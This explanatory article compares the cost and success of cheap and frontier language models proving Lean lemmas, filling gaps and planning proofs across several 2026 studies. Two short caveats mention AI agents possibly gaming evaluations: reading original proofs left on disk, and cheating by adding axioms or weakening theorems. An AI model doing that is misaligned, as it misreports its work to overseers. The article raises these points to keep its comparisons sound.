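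EUREKA's token cost is hypothetical. The model ran on a university supercomputer, and Ganguly and colleagues calculated what DeepSeek would have charged for the same tokens. Their figure excludes the cost of the hardware and energy actually used.

These averages exclude the cost of training the model and of the trial runs researchers make while designing a harness. The developer of a general model can spread the training cost over many users who never use Lean, but a Lean specialist has far fewer users, so its low running costs leave out a larger share of the real expense.

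These costs also leave out people's time. According to Aarhus University, its mathematician Gergely Bérczi chose suitable problems for AlphaProof Nexus, checked the system's solutions and helped write its proofs in ordinary mathematical language. People also had to check Aleph's corrections to PutnamBench. When a proof costs 17 cents in tokens, paying a mathematician for the few minutes it takes to read the statement costs much more.

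## Cheap models as lemma provers

Lean rejects bad proofs, so a lemma prover's failed attempts waste only tokens and time, and a slightly weaker model may be the better choice if it costs much less. Asher and colleagues, the team behind the formalization application Numina Fuse, ran the most direct test. Proof search was their largest expense, so they compared seven models as lemma provers between May and July 2026.

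The test used all 52 lemmas and theorems from four finished developments, which covered generating functions for the Catalan numbers, the finite Ramsey theorem, the fundamental group of the circle, and the connectivity of Cayley graphs, which represent groups as networks. For each lemma, the model received everything that came before it, fully proved, and the lemma itself with `sorry` in place of its proof. All the models ran in Claude Code with the same prompt and tools, including Lean's language server and a search engine for Mathlib. They had one attempt per lemma, with a limit of 80 turns and 30 minutes, and a proof counted only if Comparator accepted it.

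The researchers judged each lemma's difficulty by the length of its original proof. Easy lemmas had proofs of up to 4 lines, medium ones 5 to 15 lines, and hard ones more than 15.

| Model | Easy (16) | Medium (23) | Hard (13) | All 52 | Cost per solved lemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao Seed 2.1 Turbo | 16 | 23 | 13 | 52 | $0.080 |
| Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro | 16 | 23 | 12 | 51 | $0.162 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16 | 23 | 12 | 51 | $0.421 |
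| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 | 22 | 12 | 49 | $0.526 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 16 | 22 | 11 | 49 | $0.398 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 14 | 23 | 10 | 47 | $0.041 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 15 | 20 | 10 | 45 | $0.218 |

DeepSeek V4 Flash solved two fewer lemmas than Claude Opus 4.8, at about a thirteenth of the cost per solved lemma. Doubao Seed 2.1 Turbo, from ByteDance, solved every lemma for 8 cents each. These costs include failed attempts.

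The savings were again smaller than list prices suggested. Opus cost between 19 and 93 times as much per token as Flash, depending on the kind of token, but Flash ended up only 13 times cheaper, so it must have used more tokens. Flash was also slower, averaging 6.4 minutes per attempt compared with 2.9 for Opus. Kimi K2.6's output costs about a sixth as much per token as Opus's, but Kimi cost three-quarters as much per solved lemma.

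### Whether 52 lemmas are enough

The scores are too close to rank the models. The cheapest model proved 47 of 52 lemmas, which gives a 95% confidence interval (the range of true success rates reasonably consistent with the result) of about 79% to 96%. The best model proved all 52, which gives an interval of about 93% to 100%, so the two overlap.

All the models attempted the same lemmas, so comparing them lemma by lemma is more informative. Doubao Turbo solved five lemmas that Flash did not, and Flash solved none that Turbo missed. If the two were equally good, all five differences would favour the same model about one time in 16. Three of Flash's five failures were network timeouts, which don't reflect its ability to prove theorems. Three of DeepSeek V4 Pro's failures, all on hard lemmas, happened because the provider did not respond.

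The evidence on hard lemmas is even weaker because there were only 13 of them. Flash solved 10, which is consistent with a true success rate from 50% to 92%. Asher and colleagues acknowledge that a single run is not enough to rank scores of 49, 51 and 52. All 364 attempts cost about $91, so repeating the experiment a few times would have been affordable.

The original proofs were also on the same disk, and the agents could reach them through the shell. Each model produced between three and eight solutions identical to the originals. Wholesale copying is unlikely, because these solutions were all one to three lines long and several models found most of them. However, comparing the text would not reveal a proof that an agent had read and then reworded.

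Perhaps the study's biggest limitation is that someone had already proved every lemma, and the results needed for each proof were in the folder. A model working from an unfinished plan also encounters false lemmas, and true ones that depend on results nobody has stated yet. Even the hard lemmas in the study were textbook material. The study is good evidence that cheap models can fill in routine `sorry` placeholders, but much weaker evidence about how they handle difficult lemmas.

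### A larger test on programs

*Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* uses a much larger sample of 1,325 theorems, each stating that a Rust program meets its specification. The researchers are testing their own verification system. The theorems concern code, not mathematics, but their statements are fixed in the same way.

One of the programs reverses the digits of a whole number. Its loop moves the last digit of one number to the end of another, so the pair 123 and 0 becomes 12 and 3, then 1 and 32, then 0 and 321. To prove the program works, a model has to find a loop invariant, a fact that stays true on every pass. Here the invariant is that finishing the reversal from the current pair always gives the same answer. The theorem's statement doesn't include this invariant, so even a lemma prover must do some planning.

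Claude Opus 5.5 proved all 1,325 theorems. The researchers then tested nine models on a sample of ten of these theorems, with one attempt per theorem at each of five levels of reasoning effort. Each attempt could include up to ten official checks of the proof. The table shows seven of the models.

| Model | Low | Medium | High | Extra high | Maximum | Cost per proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
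| Claude Fable 5.1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | $3.59–7.97 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | $1.20–3.57 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | $0.94–2.56 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | $0.44–1.04 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | $0.39–0.49 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0 | 0 | 3 | 8 | 8 | $0.17–0.22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

The older Haiku 4.5 failed every theorem it tried, while Haiku 5.5 proved all ten at medium effort and above, so a cheap model's results can go out of date within a generation. GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest model that proved any theorem, proved none below high effort. For the stronger models, more effort mainly raised the cost.

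Ten theorems are too few to say much about hard cases, so the researchers ran three further tests:

- GPT-6 Luna, at extra-high effort, tried all 1,325 theorems and proved 1,146 of them, or 86%. Opus 5.5 proved the rest.
- Sonnet 5.5, at low effort, tried the 50 theorems on which Opus had spent the most time. It proved all 50 at a median cost of $2.17, compared with $2.73 for Opus. Sonnet had better instructions, which the researchers had revised after the first run, so the comparison is not quite fair to Opus.
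- Haiku 5.5 tried the ten theorems that had cost the most in the Luna run, including five that Luna had failed to prove. It proved all ten at the two highest effort levels. At low effort it gave up on every one within about two minutes.

Haiku's ten proofs cost $34.64 at maximum effort, or about $3.46 each, several times its average on the easier sample. On the five theorems that Luna had failed to prove, Haiku cost only 13% less than Opus. So a cheap model can prove hard theorems of this kind, but it may lose most of its price advantage on them.

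### Proofs for less than a cent

*Evaluation of LLMs for Mathematical Formalization in Lean* (Klingner, Bladek and colleagues, 2026) reports even lower costs. It tested 14 models on 50 problems from miniF2F and 50 from miniCTX. miniCTX is closer to a lemma prover's job because its theorems depend on definitions and lemmas stated earlier in a file. According to the abstract, two open-weight models, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, achieved competitive accuracy at less than $0.01 per correct proof.

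The researchers scored each model in two ways. For pass@k, it wrote 32 independent proofs of each theorem. If c of the n = 32 proofs are correct, the chance that a random selection of k includes a correct one is:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k proofs from n. If four of 32 proofs are correct, the chance that a random choice of k = 8 includes at least one correct proof is 70%. The pass@k score averages this chance over all problems.

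The other measure, refine@k, is the share of theorems proved within k turns of a single chain of repairs. Each new prompt includes only the latest proof and its errors. Each model had only one chain per theorem, so the result depends partly on luck.

| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | miniF2F | miniCTX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $2 / $12 | 92% refine@32, 86% pass@32 | among the top two |
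| Claude Opus 4.7 | $5 / $25 | among the top two | 86% refine@32, 64% pass@32 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | $0.30 / $0.90 | third | about 20 points below the best |
| GPT-OSS 120B | $0.15 / $0.60 | about average | just behind the top two |

Neither cheap model did well on both sets. Nemotron was better at self-contained competition problems, and GPT-OSS was better at theorems that depend on earlier material. GPT-OSS's result is more relevant to sorry-filling. However, many of the miniCTX theorems share names with Mathlib theorems, such as `Matrix.det_updateCol_add_self`, so the models may have seen the proofs in training.

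In the body of the paper, Klingner and colleagues give the cost as about $0.01 per attempt, not per correct proof. An attempt appears to be a single response, since 16,384 tokens of GPT-OSS output, the limit on reasoning, cost just under a cent. A theorem therefore costs about 32 cents if the model needs 32 responses to prove it, or if all 32 fail. The headline figure fits theorems that the model proves almost immediately, but the accuracy scores are based on up to 32 tries. The savings are still large, since the most expensive model cost about 7.5 cents per response, or $2.40 for 32.

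Error messages helped less consistently than earlier experiments with repair loops suggested. On average, refine@32 scored 7.7 points higher than pass@32 on miniF2F but 1.4 points lower on miniCTX. On miniCTX, Opus 4.7 gained 22 points from repair, Gemini 3 Flash lost 24, and GPT-OSS scored the same both ways. The researchers suspect that smaller models cannot keep enough context to remember earlier errors. That doesn't fit the procedure very well, because each model saw only its latest proof and the resulting errors. It seems more likely that some chains got stuck on a bad first idea, while independent attempts could each start differently. Requena and colleagues found that notes from earlier rounds reduce this problem, but refine@k does not allow them.

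The cheap models also failed in different ways. In about 35% of its failures, Nemotron produced nothing that Lean could run, partly because it exceeded the token limit and the provider returned an empty response. GPT-OSS rarely did this, but it more often supplied an expression of the wrong type (28% of its failures) or used a name that does not exist (15%), both the highest rates of any model. A library search tool could catch many of the invented names, so GPT-OSS might gain more from a full agent than one would expect from these scores.

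### Open gaps in real projects

All the theorems in the Fuse and VeriContest tests turned out to be provable, but mathematicians can't be sure that the gaps in an unfinished project are. *SorryDB* (Letson, Sarra and colleagues, 2026) collected 5,663 of these gaps from 78 public Lean projects and tested provers on a sample of 1,000 that favoured the most recent gaps. More than half came from projects to formalize a particular theorem or theory, and the rest from teaching materials, libraries, software tools and benchmarks.

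Some of the gaps are tiny. One, from a teaching game about real analysis, takes a line or two. The model has to show that a < c, given that a is in a set, c is the set's least upper bound, and a ≠ c. But a gap in the Fermat's Last Theorem project needs a general result about measures on groups, and the author left a comment in the code as a reminder to prove that result first.

A solution can only replace the `sorry`. It cannot add imports or state new lemmas outside the theorem. The verifier checks that the file compiles, that it contains exactly one fewer `sorry` and that the other gaps have not changed. The results from the January 2026 snapshot were much lower than in the Fuse study:

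| Method | Gaps filled, of 1,000 | Total cost | Cost per filled gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, with errors and library search | 303 | $967 | $3.19 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, with errors | 279 | $792 | $2.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with errors | 271 | $1,891 | $6.98 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 32 separate tries | 205 | $5,614 | $27.39 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, 32 separate tries | 205 | $1,989 | $9.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 32 separate tries | 154 | $1,101 | $7.15 |
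| GPT-5.2, 32 separate tries | 132 | $313 | $2.37 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, 32 separate tries | 113 | at most $1,227 | at most $10.86 |
| Lean's automatic tactics | 84 | – | – |
| Qwen 3, 32 separate tries | 81 | $171 | $2.11 |
| Kimina-Prover, 32 separate tries | 77 | at most $482 | at most $6.26 |

The methods that used Lean's error messages had up to 16 rounds. With these messages, Gemini 3 Flash filled slightly more gaps than Claude Opus 4.5 for less than half the money. But most of each method's spending went on gaps it never filled, so even Gemini 3 Flash cost about $3 per filled gap, compared with 4 to 8 cents per success for the cheapest models in the Fuse study.

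Gemini 3 Flash did much more reasoning than Opus. In the 32 separate tries, Flash averaged about 20,000 tokens of output per try, while Opus averaged about 530 and GPT-5.2 about 260. Outputs as short as those last two have little room for anything but the proof. In the repair loop, Flash wrote nearly five times as much output as Opus. The comparison shows that a cheap model with plenty of reasoning can match an expensive one with little, but not that the two are equally capable.

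The result also seems to conflict with the AxProverBase experiments, in which Claude models proved about three times as many theorems as Gemini models. Many of Gemini's errors in those experiments were invalid imports, and models don't write imports in SorryDB. Narrow tasks may therefore suit cheaper models partly because they leave fewer chances for mistakes unrelated to the proof.

### Why specialists fell behind

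Goedel-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover filled fewer gaps than general models that cost no more per success, such as GPT-5.2. Both were trained heavily on competition problems and on outdated versions of Lean, and Letson and colleagues suggest that they had also learned to prove complete theorems rather than fill a gap partway through one. The two models did relatively better on gaps from benchmark repositories, which supports the view that competition training was part of the problem.

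For example, Goedel-Prover-V2 had to fill a gap in a project on Brownian motion by showing that if a path is càdlàg, so is the square of its length. The project has its own definition of a càdlàg path, one that is continuous from the right and has a limit from the left at every point. The model wrote an outline and left every important step as `sorry`. One of those steps was to prove that the new path is continuous from the left, which is false for a path that jumps.

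Gemini 3 Flash solved it directly from the definition. If the original path is continuous from the right, so is its squared length, and if the path has left limit l, its squared length has left limit ‖l‖². The proof is only a few lines long, but finding it requires reading the project's definition.

Klingner and colleagues also found that specialists did badly on theorems with local context. The Goedel models and the first Leanstral trailed every general model on miniCTX by more than 20 points at pass@32. The Goedel result is partly an artefact. Those models scored no better with 32 tries than with one, so the setting that makes responses vary was probably not working. They also got a standard prompt instead of the one they were trained on. With its own prompt, the larger Goedel-Prover-V2 had scored 88.1% on miniF2F at pass@32.

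All of these are early specialists. Neither study tested Leanstral 1.5, which did much better than its predecessor on FLTEval.

### Different methods fill different gaps

Together, the methods tested on SorryDB filled 357 gaps, 54 more than the best one alone. Lean's automatic tactics filled some gaps that no language model did. The tactic `exact?` searches the library for a single theorem that closes the goal. It was especially useful in teaching projects, where the exercise is often already a theorem in Mathlib. The tactic `grind` combines several kinds of automated reasoning and worked across a wider range of projects. These tactics use no tokens, so it makes sense to try them before any model.

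Searching the library helps with some gaps and hinders work on others. In a project on the central limit theorem, one gap required a proof that a function on a product space is integrable. The tactics and the search-equipped agent found suitable theorems in Mathlib, while models without search tried to write the proof themselves and failed. On the Brownian motion gap, the agent kept searching for a theorem to cite and ended up using one that does not exist, while the same model without search wrote the proof directly. Overall, search filled a net 24 more gaps for $176, or about $7 each.

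Some of the extra 54 may be due to chance. A model can miss a gap in one run and fill it in another, so rerunning the best agent would probably have filled some of those gaps too. Letson and colleagues ran each repair method only once, so the results do not show how much of the gain comes from using different methods.

### How many gaps can anyone fill?

Nobody knows the highest possible score on SorryDB. Some gaps may be false as stated, especially since the collection includes work-in-progress branches where definitions may still be changing. The sample also includes 20 gaps from Google DeepMind's collection of formalized conjectures and 14 from a repository devoted to the Millennium Prize Problems, and filling some of these presumably required solving an open problem. If a fifth of the 1,000 gaps were impossible to fill, the best agent's score would rise from 30% of all gaps to 38% of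 the fillable ones. Letson and colleagues suggest trying to prove the negation of each unfilled gap, which would identify at least some of the false ones.

Scores on later snapshots could also fall even as provers improve, because people with better tools will fill the easy gaps in their projects and leave the harder ones. The researchers plan to allow for this by rating provers against one another, as chess players are rated, and by releasing a new snapshot every six months. According to the SorryDB project page, the database updates every night, and the developers hope to add a public leaderboard. No later snapshot with published scores seems to have followed the January one by early December 2026.

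The 30% figure is badly out of date because all the models in the test date from 2025, and cheap models have improved a great deal since then, as the two generations of Claude Haiku show. Running DeepSeek V4 Flash or Haiku 5.5 on a fresh snapshot would show how far their success on finished developments carries over to unfinished ones.

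## Choosing a model for each step and stopping early

The Lean compiler can check a cheap model's proof at almost no cost, so an expensive model only has to try the theorems the cheap one failed to prove. With ordinary questions, it's often hard to tell whether a cheap model's answer is good enough, so systems that pass questions from cheap models to expensive ones usually rely on indirect signs, such as the cheap model's confidence or whether several of its answers agree.

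### Trying the cheap model first

Suppose a cheap model costs c₁ per lemma on average and proves a share p₁ of the lemmas, and an expensive model costs c₂ per lemma. If the expensive model tries only what the cheap one failed to prove, the expected cost per lemma is:

c₁ + (1 − p₁) × c₂

This is less than c₂ whenever p₁ is greater than c₁/c₂.

In the 52-lemma test by Asher and colleagues, DeepSeek V4 Flash attempted every lemma for a total of $1.91 and failed on five. Claude Opus 4.8 cost $25.80 on the same 52, or about 50 cents each, so running it only on Flash's five failures would add about $2.48. The total of $4.39 is about a sixth of the cost of using Opus for everything. At these prices, trying Flash first would save money even if it proved only four of the 52 lemmas.

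That estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the five failures would each cost Opus's average price. Lemmas that one model fails to prove tend to be harder for the next one too. If these five each cost four times that average, the total would be $11.83, and the saving would fall from 83% to 54%. Opus might also fail on some of them, since it missed three of the 52. The bias may be small in this test, because three of Flash's five failures were network timeouts.

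The backup doesn't have to be a frontier model. Doubao Seed 2.1 Turbo proved all 52 lemmas by itself for $4.17, slightly less than the estimate for Flash and Opus together. Flash followed by Turbo would cost about $2.31. The main drawback of starting with Flash is time, since Flash followed by Opus would take about 6.7 minutes per lemma on average, compared with 2.9 for Opus alone.

*Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* reports the cost of an actual run in which Claude Opus 5.5 proved the 179 of 1,325 program theorems that GPT-6 Luna had failed to prove. The run cost $643, 64% less than the $1,792 for Opus alone. All of the saving came from the theorems that Luna proved. The other 179 cost about 9% more than with Opus alone, because the total included Luna's failed attempts.

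Some of Luna's sessions have no recorded cost. Even if Luna had accounted for the whole $643 and the missing sessions cost as much as the others, the total would be about $764, still 57% below the cost of Opus alone. The median proof took 32 minutes instead of 3, although the 32 minutes include abandoned attempts and recovery from technical problems. The two runs also differed in that Opus could consult other accepted proofs in the first and start from Luna's failed attempts in the second.

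A good first model also costs little when it fails. Claude Haiku 5.5, at low effort, stopped without a proof on each of the ten most expensive theorems from the Luna run, and the ten attempts cost 15 cents in total. Many provers instead keep going until they reach a fixed limit, so a rule for stopping them earlier helps.

### A rule for giving up

Rögnvaldsson, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing the Cost-Quality Tradeoff of Agentic Theorem Provers in Lean*, developed such a rule at ETH Zurich. After each failed attempt, their agent predicts the chance q that one more attempt will succeed and the cost c of making it. It tries again only if:

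q − λc > 0

The user chooses λ, which sets how heavily cost counts. The condition is equivalent to c/q < 1/λ, so 1/λ is the most the user will pay per success on average.

In this agent, a general model splits the theorem into lemmas, and the 8-billion-parameter Goedel-Prover-V2 writes the proofs. The agent first proves the theorem with the lemmas assumed, then proves only the lemmas that this proof used. If it gives up on any of them, it discards the plan and starts another, trying at most eight plans. Giving up too early can throw away lemmas it has already proved, but continuing wastes money if the remaining lemma is one it can't prove.

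The cost prediction is simply the average number of tokens in earlier attempts at the same lemma. To predict the chance of success, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to records of past attempts. It uses three features:

- how many attempts have failed so far;
- how similar the failed proofs are to one another;
- how varied their error messages are.

The fitted model gives the next attempt a 0.8% chance of success when all three features are at their average values. The chance drops to 0.3% if the errors are one standard deviation more repetitive than average, and rises to 2.1% if they are one standard deviation more varied. If an attempt takes 20,000 tokens and λ is 0.0000002 per token, then λc is 0.4%, so the agent would try again in the average case but give up when the errors are repetitive.

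Similar proofs also raise the predicted chance of success. Rögnvaldsson and colleagues suggest that similar proofs with different errors come from a model that has settled on an approach and is still varying the details, while a model that keeps making the same error is probably stuck.

The rule cut computation by 28.2% on average, compared with a fixed number of attempts at the same success rate. At one setting, the fixed policy solved 44.0% of the problems, and the rule solved 43.7% with 29% less computation. The 28.2% comes from one random division of the problems into a training half and a test half. Over 16 such divisions, the average reduction was 24.1%.

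Better predictions could save much more. A version given each lemma's true success rate cut the cost by 71.9%, while one that only counted failed attempts saved 13.4%. When the researchers switched to the 32-billion-parameter Goedel-Prover-V2 and stronger supporting models, the rule saved 15.2% without refitting and 20.0% after refitting.

All these results come from 85 PutnamBench problems, which the researchers chose because the larger Goedel-Prover-V2, a closely related model, had already solved them. Stopping early might save more on a real project with more goals that the prover can't prove, but the experiment can't show how much. The experiment also replayed independent proof attempts that the prover had written in advance. In a repair loop, each attempt builds on the last and the history grows, so past attempts may predict the cost of the next one less well.

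The same idea extends to more than two choices. An agent could estimate q and c for another attempt, a repair, a further split or a switch to a stronger model, and choose the action with the highest q − λc. Rögnvaldsson and colleagues proposed this but did not test it because of the expense.

### Reasoning only when it helps

Training can also reduce the number of tokens each attempt uses. *EconProver* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025) found that the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Prover-V2 often reasoned at length about problems it could solve without reasoning. On miniF2F, one attempt with long reasoning used 4,488 tokens and solved 58.6% of the problems. Eight attempts without reasoning used fewer tokens in total and solved 63.1%.

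One method trained provers on pairs of answers to the same problem. The preferred answer was the direct proof if the original model could solve the problem directly, and the one with long reasoning if it couldn't. A second training stage produced eight short learned prefixes that steer parallel attempts in different directions, so that fewer repeat the same idea. The resulting version of the 8-billion-parameter Goedel-Prover-V2 performed about as well as the original with 12% of the tokens. The saving depends on the benchmark having many easy problems, as miniF2F does. On harder problems, less reasoning can cost more overall, as it did for Gemini 3.1 Pro in h1.

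### Predicting what a plan will cost

*LEVER* applies cost predictions to whole plans. It keeps several ways of splitting a theorem, and a language model estimates the cost of proving each remaining goal, with estimates ranging from about 2 to 51 cents. LEVER works on the plan with the lowest expected remaining cost and updates its estimates as real costs come in. If a plan begins to look expensive, LEVER can request a new one.

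On 80 of the harder PutnamBench problems, with a limit of $3 per problem, LEVER solved 96.3% at an average cost of $0.95. NEAR AI's agent, which keeps everything in one long conversation, solved 80.0% at an average of $1.44. Both used DeepSeek-V4-Flash. These costs assume that both systems get the cached price on 90% of their input. With the shares they actually achieved, LEVER's saving falls from 34% to 16%.

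Most of the saving probably came from shorter conversation histories, not from the cost predictions. LEVER gives each goal its own conversation, and it read less than half as many input tokens. It rarely rejected a plan because of the predicted cost.

### CoCo-Prover's graph, router and specialists

*Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (October 2026) presents CoCo-Prover, a system that proves that programs meet their specifications and chooses among several kinds of action at every step. Most goals in such proofs are routine, but a few depend on finding the right idea, such as a loop invariant, so spending the same effort on every goal is wasteful.

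CoCo-Prover keeps a graph with two levels. The lower level records the goals within each theorem or lemma and the proof steps that could settle them. A goal needs only one successful step, but a step succeeds only if all the subgoals it creates are proved. The upper level records which theorems and lemmas depend on which others. A proof can use an unproved lemma, but it stays provisional until the lemma is proved. If the lemma turns out to be false, CoCo-Prover reopens only the work that relied on it.

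Each round has three steps:

1. A scheduler, which uses no language model, collects the open goals that are ready to work on.
2. A router, usually with a model call, groups similar goals and chooses a group, a specialist, the reasoning effort and the number of retries. It bases the choice on the goals, earlier failures, any counterexamples and the money spent so far.
3. The specialist does the work, Lean checks it, and CoCo-Prover adds the result to the graph. The router can then revise its own written rules.

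There are four specialists:

- **Deterministic Automation** tries Lean tactics without calling a model.
- **Proof Writer** writes a proof and repairs it, and keeps the finished part if it runs out of budget.
- **Lemma Planner** proposes lemmas, especially ones that several goals can share. CoCo-Prover tests each lemma on random values where possible, and then on edge cases that a model suggests.
- **Recovery Reviewer** examines failures, looks for counterexamples and decides whether to go back and take another route.

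The router starts with the rule of choosing, among actions equally likely to lead to a complete proof, the one that makes the whole task cheapest. Suppose a goal costs $5 to prove directly, while a helper lemma costs $6 to prove and then makes the goal free. Proving the lemma costs $1 more if only one goal can use it, but saves $4 if two can. A router that considered each goal separately would never choose the lemma.

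CoCo-Prover chooses the job and the amount of reasoning for each step, but not the model, because all the specialists in a run use the same backbone.

### Where the savings come from

One task in CLEVER, a benchmark of short programs, involves a function that joins the numbers from 0 to n with spaces. The specification splits the result at the spaces and compares the pieces with the original numbers. The proof must show that splitting undoes joining, but Lean's core library has no such theorem for strings.

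CoCo-Prover worked down from the specification to strings, then to lists of characters, then to bytes, using nine lemmas. It used high reasoning effort for seven planning steps and low effort for eleven proof-writing steps. The proof cost $2.36 with GPT-5.6-Terra as the underlying model.

With the same model, OpenAI's coding agent Codex needed $8.67, and Humanize, the agent that Humanfia used on PutnamBench, needed $10.74. AxProverBase spent $5.48 and failed. Codex used a similar set of lemmas, but $6.67 of its $8.67 went on rereading its conversation history at the cached rate. It read about 27 million tokens, compared with 2.5 million for CoCo-Prover. As with LEVER, the saving came more from keeping each conversation short than from finding a better argument.

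The researchers chose this example to illustrate the benefits, and the average saving is smaller. They compare costs only on problems that both systems solved. Otherwise, a system would look cheap if it gave up early on hard problems, or if it cheated by adding an axiom or weakening the theorem. But the comparison leaves out money spent on failures, which made up most of the cost for some systems in earlier sections.

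The strongest competitor was Humanize. With GPT-5.6-Terra, which the researchers consider their strongest backbone, CoCo-Prover's savings on three benchmarks of single functions were:

| Benchmark | Solved by both | Humanize | CoCo-Prover | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVER | 157 | $136.60 | $94.40 | 30.9% |
| Verina | 187 | $299.50 | $244.50 | 18.4% |
| AlgoVeri | 66 | $67.40 | $66.60 | 1.3% |

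The headline saving of "up to 30.9%" is the largest of these three, and the saving across all 410 problems was about 19%. The AlgoVeri result could easily be due to chance, since repeated runs on ten of its problems varied in cost by about a third. Savings over Humanize were larger with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, at 49% to 77%, perhaps partly because Humanize was designed around other companies' coding agents.

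To find out which parts matter, the researchers removed them one at a time and ran each version on 30 problems with Gemini-3.5-Flash:

| Version | Total cost | Change | Solved, of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete system | $110.94 | – | 30 |
| Fixed order of specialists, no router | $155.20 | +39.9% | 29 |
| No Lemma Planner | $157.06 | +41.6% | 27 |
| No Deterministic Automation | $117.39 | +5.8% | 29 |

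The router and the Lemma Planner clearly reduce costs. The effect of automation could be due to chance, because repeated runs of the complete system with this backbone varied by 2% to 8%. On AlgoVeri, removing automation made the proofs slightly cheaper, because automatic tactics sometimes split a goal into pointless pieces.

CoCo-Prover also tends to be slower. With GPT-5.6-Terra and Gemini-3.5-Flash, it took longer per solved CLEVER problem than the corresponding coding agents, because it checks one piece of work before choosing the next.

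### From single functions to repositories

The cheapest backbone did very well on separate theorems and badly on whole repositories:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.6-Terra | Gemini-3.5-Flash | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVER (161 problems) | 100% | 100% | 96.9% |
| Verina (189) | 100% | 98.4% | 100% |
| AlgoVeri (77) | 89.6% | 80.5% | 93.5% |
| NTP4VC (300) | 89.3% | 94.7% | 95.0% |
| Vero (43 repositories) | 53.5% | 60.5% | 14.0% |

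On the first four benchmarks combined, DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 702 of 727 problems, the most of the three models. Its successful proofs cost about 40 cents each at peak prices, compared with 96 cents for GPT-5.6-Terra and $2.25 for Gemini-3.5-Flash. Gemini's price per token is lower than GPT-5.6-Terra's, but it cost more than twice as much per proof.

The last row comes from *Vero* (2026), a benchmark of 43 Lean projects based on real software repositories. Each project has several modules, and their theorems share definitions and lemmas. CoCo-Prover received the finished code and had to write the proofs. It completed 23 projects with GPT-5.6-Terra and 26 with Gemini-3.5-Flash, but only 6 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

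A model that does very well on single functions can still complete few projects, because small differences in reliability compound over many theorems. One Vero project has 56 theorems to prove. If success on each theorem were independent, a system that proved each with probability 0.99 would finish the project 57% of the time, and one with probability 0.965 would finish it only 14% of the time.

Ordinary coding agents with the same three models completed at most three of the 43 projects. This probably understates what coding agents in general can do. In *Vero*'s tests, the best configuration solved 27 projects when it had to write both the code and the proofs, although an agent that writes its own code can choose code that is easier to verify.

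The strongest agent in those tests satisfied more than 80% of the individual specifications. It failed mainly at organizing the work: finding invariants that several proofs could share, building reusable libraries of lemmas and keeping the whole repository compiling. In CoCo-Prover, DeepSeek-V4-Flash had to organize the work as well as write the proofs, so we can't tell from its 14.0% result which held it back.

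## Cheap models as planners

A failed lemma proof wastes one attempt at one lemma, but a bad plan can waste everything the system spends trying to prove the plan's lemmas. Checking the skeleton in Lean may not reveal the problem, because a skeleton built on a false lemma can still compile. A low price per token is therefore a weaker reason to use a cheap model as a planner than as a lemma prover.

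### What a planner has to do

The planner first needs a mathematical argument. On competition problems, general models could often find one well before they could write it in Lean. Varambally and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which reasoning models solved about 83% of PutnamBench problems in ordinary language, with people checking the solutions. At the time, the best public specialist Lean model could prove only 13%.

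The planner then has to turn the argument into lemmas, and a lemma that is true on paper can be false in Lean. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 1 − 3 is 0. The step a − b + b = a is therefore trivial for integers but fails for natural numbers when a = 1 and b = 3, because the left side is 3. Hilbert's prompts forbid subtraction and division of natural numbers in lemmas unless the original theorem requires them.

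Each lemma also has to include its own assumptions. A written proof may say once, at the top, that n is odd, but a prover given only a lemma from the middle won't have that assumption unless the planner repeats it. Goedel-Architect's prompt requires the planner to restate every assumption a lemma uses, and missing assumptions are among the common faults that Hilbert's truth check finds.

A true lemma may still not help if it leaves the whole difficulty of the theorem in one place, as AlphaProof Nexus's lemmas often did on the Erdős problems it failed to solve. Hilbert prompts for lemmas that are simpler than the theorem and need only one to three basic tactics each.

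After a failure, the planner has to decide whether to keep going. In *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification*, the Recovery Reviewer tries concrete values to find a counterexample if the goal may be false. If the goal seems true but the current route has become expensive, it compares the likely cost of finishing with the likely cost of switching to another route. A model guesses both costs, and the cheaper route may also be less likely to work.

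On long projects, the planner also chooses definitions. Suppose one file defines the length of a path in a graph as its number of edges and another as its number of vertices. Provers can prove every lemma in both files, but combining the results requires extra lemmas to convert between the two definitions. Asher and colleagues expect that as models get better at individual proofs, it will matter more which definitions a project builds on and whether later projects can use its results.

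### When an expensive planner pays for itself

Suppose a plan costs P to write, the work on its lemmas costs L whether or not the plan succeeds, and the plan leads to a proof with probability s. If the planner starts again after each failure, the expected cost of a proof is:

(P + L) / s

Take an invented example. A cheap planner writes a plan for 5 cents and succeeds 30% of the time, while a frontier planner charges $1 and succeeds 60% of the time. The better choice depends on the cost of the lemma work:

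| Lemma work per plan | Cost per proof, cheap planner | Cost per proof, frontier planner |
|---|---|---|
| $0.20 | $0.83 | $2.00 |
| $0.90 | $3.17 | $3.17 |
| $5.00 | $16.83 | $10.00 |

The frontier planner is worth its price only when the lemma work costs more than 90 cents per plan. Cheap lemma provers reduce this cost, so they make an expensive planner harder to justify. The popular combination of a frontier planner and cheap provers therefore makes most sense on large projects, where one bad plan can be expensive even with cheap provers.

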